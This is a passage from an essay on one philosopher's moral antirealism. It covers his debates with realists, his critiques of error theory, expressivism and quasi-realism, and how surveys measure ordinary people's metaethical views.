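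The 62% also includes people with very different views. In the same survey's question about specific theories, roughly 32% chose naturalist realism and 27% chose non-naturalism. So even among philosophers, only a minority accept non-naturalist moral facts, the kind Bush calls unintelligible.

Bush pointed out that Adelstein doesn't follow the majority either. Adelstein is a utilitarian, and only 30.6% of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the wider family of views that includes utilitarianism. Adelstein answered that this disagreement dramatically lowers his confidence in utilitarianism. The discussion also covered philosophers of religion, 69.5% of whom are theists, a bigger majority than the 65.4% of metaethics specialists who are realists. Adelstein called this the best argument for theism, but said that theism was too crazy to accept and that selection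 effects were huge in that field. The reply was that selection effects might also explain the realist majority.

Adelstein believed in God by June 2025, when he published *Debate*. There's nothing wrong with changing one's mind, and intuitionists expect people to revise their intuitions as they learn more. But his change of mind suggests that someone's strong sense that a view is crazy shouldn't count for much with other people.

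Suppose the survey were twice as likely to find a realist majority if realism were true as if it were false. Someone who was 99% confident in antirealism should then become about 98% confident, so Bush is right that the survey alone needn't change his mind. Adelstein can still ask how anyone gets to 99% when so many people who know the same arguments have come to the opposite conclusion. To answer that, Bush needs a good explanation of why they went wrong. Selection and fashion are possible explanations, but Bush admits that we don't know enough about why philosophers become realists.

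### Who misunderstands whom

Adelstein also says that many people who lack his intuition do so because they are confused about what moral statements mean, while he directly understands what it is for something to be wrong. He argues that if many sceptics about quantum mechanics turned out not to understand the theory, we would have good reason to discount their views.

Bush can say the same about realists. He thinks they can't explain their central concept and may only feel that they understand it. If so, their intuitions are the ones to discount.

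In physics we could find out who was confused, because people who don't understand quantum mechanics get the calculations wrong. The nearest equivalent for moral realism is being able to explain the view, and Bush can define it, say which theories count as realist, and correct other people's misreadings of Adelstein. A realist might answer that a colour-blind person could learn to talk competently about red and green without ever seeing the difference. But people with normal colour vision can prove that they see a difference he doesn't, by separately sorting cards that look identical to him into the same piles. Realists can't do this with moral facts, because antirealists sort acts into right and wrong just as well.

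Adelstein cites the majority as evidence for realism, but his reply discounts much of the minority for misunderstanding the question. Unless he can identify the misunderstanding without looking at how they answered, he is only excluding people who disagree with him, which undermines his appeal to numbers.

Bush has a similar difficulty. Normative entanglement may explain why some people mistake a strong moral conviction for an intuition about realism, but it's a poor explanation of why Huemer, who knows the difference between the two, remains a realist. Adelstein also observes that many antirealists understand the realist's claim as he does. Error theorists, for example, think the claim is meaningful but false. If Bush is right that the non-naturalist's version of it is unintelligible, then antirealists who call that version false are as confused as the realists.

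## Why Bush is neither an error theorist nor an expressivist

Bush disagrees with other antirealists about what moral claims mean, as well as about whether realism is intelligible. Error theory holds that people who call something wrong are trying and failing to report stance-independent facts. Expressivism holds that they are expressing attitudes, and relativism that they are saying what some set of standards forbids. These standard antirealist theories are each supposed to cover moral claims in general. Bush rejects all three because he doubts that moral claims in general have any such meaning in common.

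### One meaning for everybody

Bush credits this doubt largely to the philosopher Michael Gill. In *Indeterminacy and variability in meta-ethics*, Gill (2009) questioned the assumption, behind much mid-twentieth-century metaethics, that ordinary moral talk is uniform and determinate. Philosophers took it to be uniform in that everyone who calls something wrong means the same thing. They took it to be determinate in that what people mean settles whether, for instance, moral judgments describe facts or express attitudes. Gill suggested that ordinary moral talk may be much less uniform and determinate than they assumed.

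In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bush explains that the assumption survived because philosophers started with cases that suited their own theories, then explained away the other side's cases. Someone who tells a bully that hitting is wrong seems to be giving an order, which suits a non-cognitivist. Someone who wonders whether abortion is wrong seems to be looking for a fact, which suits a realist. On Gill's alternative, both sides may be right about their own cases, and in other cases the speaker may have no metaethical commitment.

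Bush also complains that philosophers analyse "murder is wrong" as a sentence that nobody in particular has said. A researcher can study violence by watching children fight in a playground, but the phrase "one person punching another" isn't an act of violence. Bush thinks the "murder is wrong" of philosophy papers is likewise only a toy version of a moral judgment, without the context that would show what a real speaker was doing.

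Some philosophers do make claims about ordinary people. A discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center (2010) quotes Frank Jackson, who considers it "part of current folk morality" that enough critical reflection would resolve moral disagreements. Sarkissian (2017), in *Folk Platitudes as the Explananda of Philosophical Metaethics*, suggests that realism's popularity among philosophers may be related to their habit of basing theories on what they think ordinary people say.

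Greenberg suggested in defence that philosophers are interested only in one kind of moral claim and can ignore the rest. Bush says he would accept a theory that fitted 99% of speakers, but that nobody has evidence that any theory does. If the kind of claim that interests philosophers turned out to make up 2% of moral talk, it would be odd to build a theory of morality on it.

This argument is a bigger problem for error theorists and expressivists than for realists, who, as Kahane pointed out, don't need to make any claim about what ordinary speakers mean. But realists can no longer call their view common sense.

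### Rain and quantum mechanics

Bush suspects that most people have no definite metaethical view. This goes further than rejecting uniformity, which is compatible with every speaker having a definite view, some realist and others relativist, for example. Bush illustrates the point with two friends planning a barbecue. Alex thinks it might rain at the weekend. Sam answers that either it will or it won't, and that they should take the chance. Physicists disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics, and on the many-worlds interpretation it might rain in one branch of the universe and stay dry in another. It would be absurd to ask which interpretation Alex and Sam had in mind, because they were only talking about the weather. Bush thinks that people who say "murder is wrong" are likewise only talking about murder. On LessWrong, Bush calls such statements normative claims, not metaethical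 ones.

The analogy shows that a claim can be meaningful without implying any theory of what ultimately makes it true. It helps less with whether moral claims are true. Every serious interpretation of quantum mechanics allows for rain, so Alex's forecast can come true whichever is correct. But error theorists think nothing makes "murder is wrong" true, and realists think something does. *Debate* leaves antirealists only the options behind the three standard theories. Bush can answer that different utterances fall under different options and that some are too indefinite to classify. This answer is coherent but leaves him without a general account of when an ordinary speaker who condemns murder has said something true.

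Indeterminacy does help with a different problem. A student thesis, *Problems for Michael Gill's semantic pluralism*, raises a difficulty about agreement and disagreement for Gill's view that the meaning of moral words varies. If "wrong" has a realist meaning for Ann's neighbour and a relativist one for Ann, they may only appear to disagree when he calls abortion wrong and she says it isn't. But if neither builds a metaethical theory into the word, they can mean the same thing by it and actually disagree about abortion.

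### Mackie and the strangeness of moral facts

J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that objective values would be very strange. If something were objectively good, anyone who knew about it would be drawn to pursue it, whatever else they wanted, because "to-be-pursuedness" would somehow be part of it. Nothing else we know of is like that, and we would need an equally strange faculty to detect it. Mackie concluded that there are no such values.

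Bush agrees with Mackie that there are no stance-independent moral facts, but disagrees with him about what ordinary speakers mean. Mackie's view implies that a nurse who says it's wrong to neglect a patient has made a metaphysical mistake, whereas Bush thinks she probably hasn't made a metaphysical claim at all, and that philosophers are mistaken when they read a theory into her words.

Bush and Mackie also disagree about whether realism is clear enough to be false. Mackie had to understand what an objective value would be to find it strange. Bush says he doesn't know what a non-naturalist moral fact would be, so he can't call it strange. Mackie does have something intelligible to reject, though, since we can understand the idea of a fact that would motivate everyone who knew it and still doubt that any exist. But many non-naturalists don't believe in such facts either. They believe in external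 reasons, a notion Bush finds unintelligible.

If Mackie were right about what people mean and Bush were right that the realist's notion makes no sense, then ordinary moral talk, including what the nurse said, would be meaningless. That is harder to believe than error theory. Bush's position therefore depends on most people not using the realist's notion.

### Ayer, Blackburn and the language of fact

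Bush's suspicion of concepts that nobody can define has a precedent in A. J. Ayer, the emotivist. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer agreed with the non-naturalists of his day that basic ethical concepts can't be analysed, and said this was because they are "mere pseudo-concepts". But Ayer was talking about the ordinary word "wrong", and concluded that it only expresses feeling. Bush makes the charge against the philosophers' notion of an external reason, not against the ordinary word.

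Bush argues against emotivism by pointing out that people sometimes make moral judgments calmly. For example, a jury deciding on a sentence may try to put emotion aside. An expressivist can answer that disapproval is a lasting attitude, which someone can express without feeling anything at the time. Bush also objects that some people, including realist philosophers, are obviously trying to state facts when they call things wrong. Expressivists can treat these people as exceptions, but then they need evidence about how everyone else talks.

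*Debate* includes a well-known linguistic argument against the view that moral claims are neither true nor false. "Go Dodgers" isn't true or false, and it makes no sense to ask "go Dodgers?" or to reason from it. But we can ask whether abortion is wrong, and say that if murder is wrong, so is abortion. *Contra Bentham's Bulldog on Moral Realism*, a reply on the same forum, dismisses this as a quirk of English, like Spanish speakers treating the moon as feminine. The comparison is poor, because grammatical gender doesn't affect which arguments are valid. The linguistic argument is a real problem for Ayer, but it doesn't favour realism over relativism, since we can also ask whether the soup is tasty, and reason that if it is, the children will eat it.

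Simon Blackburn developed quasi-realism partly to solve this problem. He starts from the expressivist idea that moral claims express attitudes, and tries to show that people who make them are still entitled to talk of moral truth, knowledge and error. He also allows them to say that kicking dogs would be wrong whatever anyone felt about it. In Blackburn's view, someone who says this expresses a further attitude, disapproval of kicking dogs even in imagined situations where people have come to enjoy it.

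Bush advises antirealists on the Effective Altruism Forum not to endorse quasi-realism, which he thinks already concedes too much to realists. Blackburn thinks ordinary moral talk has features that look realist and tries to justify keeping them, whereas Bush denies that it has many such features. In practice they are closer than this suggests. Bush, too, will say that undeserved pain is bad whatever other people think of it, because he disapproves of it, and Blackburn could agree with nearly all of that. They disagree about whether such talk ever looked like evidence for realism and whether moral language mainly expresses attitudes.

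### The quietist label

In the interview, Bush provisionally called his position "moral quietism". A quietist thinks that a philosophical dispute rests on confusion and disappears once people say clearly what they mean. Bush's example is the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means something a person hears. Bush hadn't really read Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher most associated with this approach, but was finding an account of Wittgenstein's method disturbingly familiar.

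Bush is a quietist about the word "moral" as well. People might disapprove of wearing pyjamas to a funeral without calling it immoral, but Bush doubts that any principle separates moral rules from other social rules. He cites research on Mongolians to suggest that some cultures may not draw the distinction at all, though he says he can't confirm this because he doesn't speak the language.

Bush seems to have made little use of the label "quietist" since. Embrace The Void described a later interview as being about moral antirealism, and in the 2025 forum debate Bush introduced himself simply as a moral antirealist. In a YouTube comment reproduced in the blog post *Part I* (2025), he calls himself "the most prolific antirealist there is", which fits poorly with quietism. But he also called himself an antirealist in 2023, so he may only have changed his emphasis. The term "quietism" was likely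 to mislead, because philosophers often use it for realists who think moral truths need no metaphysical backing. For example, 3:16 AM's *Pragmatist Quietism in Meta-Ethics* is an interview with Andrew Sepielli about an "objectivist quietism", which is not what Bush meant by the term.

### What the surveys measure

Bush has worked on the evidence for indeterminacy for years. He lists a 2016 talk with the researcher David Moss on "variability, inconsistency, & indeterminacy", and indeterminacy became the subject of his dissertation. He told Greenberg that his research had led him to suspect that people's answers to metaethical questions vary so much because most people have no metaethical position.

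Psychologists usually study people's metaethical views by describing a moral disagreement and asking whether both sides could be correct. They count "at least one must be mistaken" as an objectivist answer and "both could be correct" as a relativist one. Most participants give objectivist answers about some issues, such as racial discrimination, and relativist answers about others, such as abortion. Many researchers conclude that ordinary people are metaethical pluralists, objectivist about some moral questions and relativist about others.

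In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, Bush and Moss (2020) argue that most participants don't understand the question as the researchers intend. In an influential 2008 study, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked participants why another person might disagree with them. They excluded only 7 of 102 answers for misreading the disagreement. When Bush recoded 100 of those answers, only about 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral views. Another 44% seemed to attribute it to something else, and 15% were unclear. One participant, for example, supposed that a person who didn't condemn robbing a bank must be imagining extreme circumstances.

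The philosopher James Beebe's results suggest another misreading. Beebe asked about a disagreement over whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday, and 45% of American participants said that both sides could be correct. In similar studies, so did 48% of participants in Poland and 53% in both China and Ecuador. Many of them probably meant that either person might be right, since nobody knows, and were not relativists about Roman history. When the question was whether New York is further north than Los Angeles, only 8% said that both could be correct. People who say that both sides could be correct about euthanasia may likewise be unsure of the answer rather than relativists.

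Bush and Moss also asked 57 American adults, recruited online, what it means to say that moral truth is objective. After they discussed their codings, Bush counted three answers as expressing the intended idea of mind-independence, and Moss counted none. Twenty-three people gave answers closer to relativism, such as that moral truth is objective "because everyone has different views". Others took "objective" to mean unbiased, which is a legitimate meaning of the word but not the one the researchers intended.

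This is strong evidence that the usual surveys are poor measures, though both coders already expected misunderstanding and coded strictly. They doubted that even the answer "it means it's a fact, not an opinion" showed understanding, because a relativist also believes in moral facts of a kind. The result is much weaker evidence for indeterminacy, because people often follow rules they can't state. Most English speakers say "big red bus" and never "red big bus", but few could explain why. People might similarly be committed to realism through how they reason about morality, yet fail to define "objective".

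Researchers can reduce misunderstanding by teaching participants the theories first. Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright did this in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020), and checked that people understood the difference between moral judgments and claims about the nature of morality. Most participants denied that there are objective moral truths. Bush puts the share who favoured antirealist positions at about 75%, with versions of relativism the most common choice, but notes that the participants were all in the United States and included groups, such as students, who are more likely to be antirealists. Bush and Moss also point out that training changes what a study measures. It may show what people would think after a short philosophy lesson rather than what they meant by "wrong" beforehand.

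Researchers also disagree about non-cognitivism. Bush mentions a survey in which it was the most common answer. Pölzler and Wright (2020) use ordinary speakers' intuitions to argue against it in *An empirical argument against moral non-cognitivism*. In *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, Hopster reads the experiments as suggesting pluralism but says current research doesn't directly address traditional metaethical questions.

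The best-supported conclusion is that the studies measure people's views poorly. Taken at face value, the answers suggest mixed views, with a good deal of antirealism. The confusion could arise because people have no definite views, or because the questions fail to bring out the views they have. Bush can fairly use these studies against realists who say without evidence that most people agree with them. But if he thinks that most people have no metaethical position, he can't also count the 75% as settled antirealists. He does deny that the results show that most people are relativists.

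### Moral mistakes

Realists can look at how people talk instead of surveying them. In an exchange in *Part I*, a commenter called Nathan observes that people say things like "I used to think that was wrong, but I was mistaken". He adds that they believe societies make moral progress rather than merely change, that a group's disapproval doesn't make something wrong, and that one side in a moral disagreement can be mistaken. Nathan concludes that people tend to accept something like realism, though they wouldn't put it that way.

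Bush answers that all of this is consistent with antirealism. People make progress as artists or towards goals they have chosen, and nobody thinks this requires stance-independent facts about art. Someone who denies that a group's disapproval makes an act wrong has rejected only agent relativism, the view that whether an act is wrong depends on the standards of the person acting or of that person's culture. An appraiser relativist, like Ann, thinks it depends on the standards of whoever is judging the act. Bush also cites a study by Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe (2018), who found cases in which people say that two speakers disagree about morality but deny that at least one of them must be incorrect.

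Bush's other main piece of evidence is *Moral progress, knowledge and error* (2024), by Pölzler, Lieuwe Zijlstra and Jacob Dijkstra. They found that people don't predominantly believe in objective moral progress, knowledge or error. Participants treated these as less objective than their scientific counterparts, and at most slightly more objective than social conventions and personal preferences. The result also held for a group of philosophers and philosophy students. This is surprising because most professional philosophers favour realism, and it suggests either that the group was unusual or that the questions didn't measure realism very well.

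Bush is less convincing about the word "mistaken". His example is a relativist who steals despite believing that stealing is wrong, but he admits that this isn't a mistake about whether stealing is wrong. A better example is someone who stops eating pork after learning how farmers keep pigs, and says she was mistaken to think eating it was fine. She had the facts wrong, and eating pork had violated her own standards all along.

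It's harder to explain someone who grew up approving of slavery, knew the relevant facts, and later came to reject it. He says he was mistaken, not that his standards have changed. An antirealist can say that he is judging his younger self by his current standards, as Ann judges imagined societies by hers. A realist will say he also means that his new standards are better, not just newer. But he would think them better anyway, judging by those same standards, so his words fit both interpretations. Bush is right that such talk doesn't show that people are realists, but for the same reason it doesn't show that they have no view.

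*Part I* suggests asking people directly whether some goals are objectively better than others, which no study known to its author has done. It's a good question, but researchers would first have to find out what participants took "objectively" to mean.

### Persuasion without moral facts

One participant in the 2025 forum debate called antirealism a "doctrine of conflict". The participant argued that if reasoning can't change what people fundamentally want, an antirealist who wants to change someone's behaviour is usually left with threats, manipulation, lies or violence. Suppose I want you to vote for my candidate. I could show you honestly that this would serve your interests, but you probably know your interests better than I do. The participant thought that a realist could also show you that the candidate's policies fit a moral view we share, or persuade you of the correct moral view,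 but that an antirealist could do neither.

Bush replied that antirealists can obviously appeal to a shared view. Two utilitarians can argue about which policy would produce more happiness even if neither believes that utilitarianism is stance-independently true, and two people from the same culture can argue about what its standards require. Bush agreed that an antirealist can't sincerely try to convince anyone of a stance-independent moral fact, but he saw little practical loss in that because he suspects that nearly everyone who argues about morality is already appealing to the listener's own values.

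As an example of appealing to someone's values, Bush said that a shopkeeper held at gunpoint by a robber can mention the security cameras and say that the police are on their way. This appeals to something the robber cares about, but it's very close to a threat. A friend pointing out that the robber's children will grow up without him would have been a better example.

The participant also suspected that an antirealist can only value what is pleasant to experience or imagine. Bush answered that he wants his daughter to live happily long after his death and would sacrifice his own welfare for that. Antirealism doesn't limit people to selfish values, so antirealists can have as much to appeal to in each other as realists do.

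The remaining difference arises when people's basic values conflict. Two realists who both want to do what is right, whatever that is, can think of themselves as looking for the same answer, and either might give way if they found it. Two antirealists can correct each other's facts and reasoning, but if they still want incompatible things, they have to compromise or fight. Realists often have to do the same, because they have no agreed way of finding the answer. Bush says it is an open empirical question whether antirealists rely more on threats. He predicts that realists are more likely to coerce people, but offers no evidence. He adds that even if antirealism made persuasion harder, that wouldn't make it false.

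Bush remarks on LessWrong that if realism is unintelligible, or as implausible as he thinks, there is less reason to worry that it will complicate work on artificial general intelligence.

Bush told Greenberg that the interesting work begins once philosophers stop asking about stance-independent facts. Researchers could collect large amounts of real moral talk, from sources such as social media and public speeches, before devising more theories about it. Philosophers could work on which norms and institutions would best serve people who want different things. There are facts about which ones would, and people can be wrong about them. But those facts will only motivate people who want an arrangement that others can live with, and someone powerful enough to ignore everyone else may not want one. Bush could still condemn that person by Bush's own standards and join with others to stop him.
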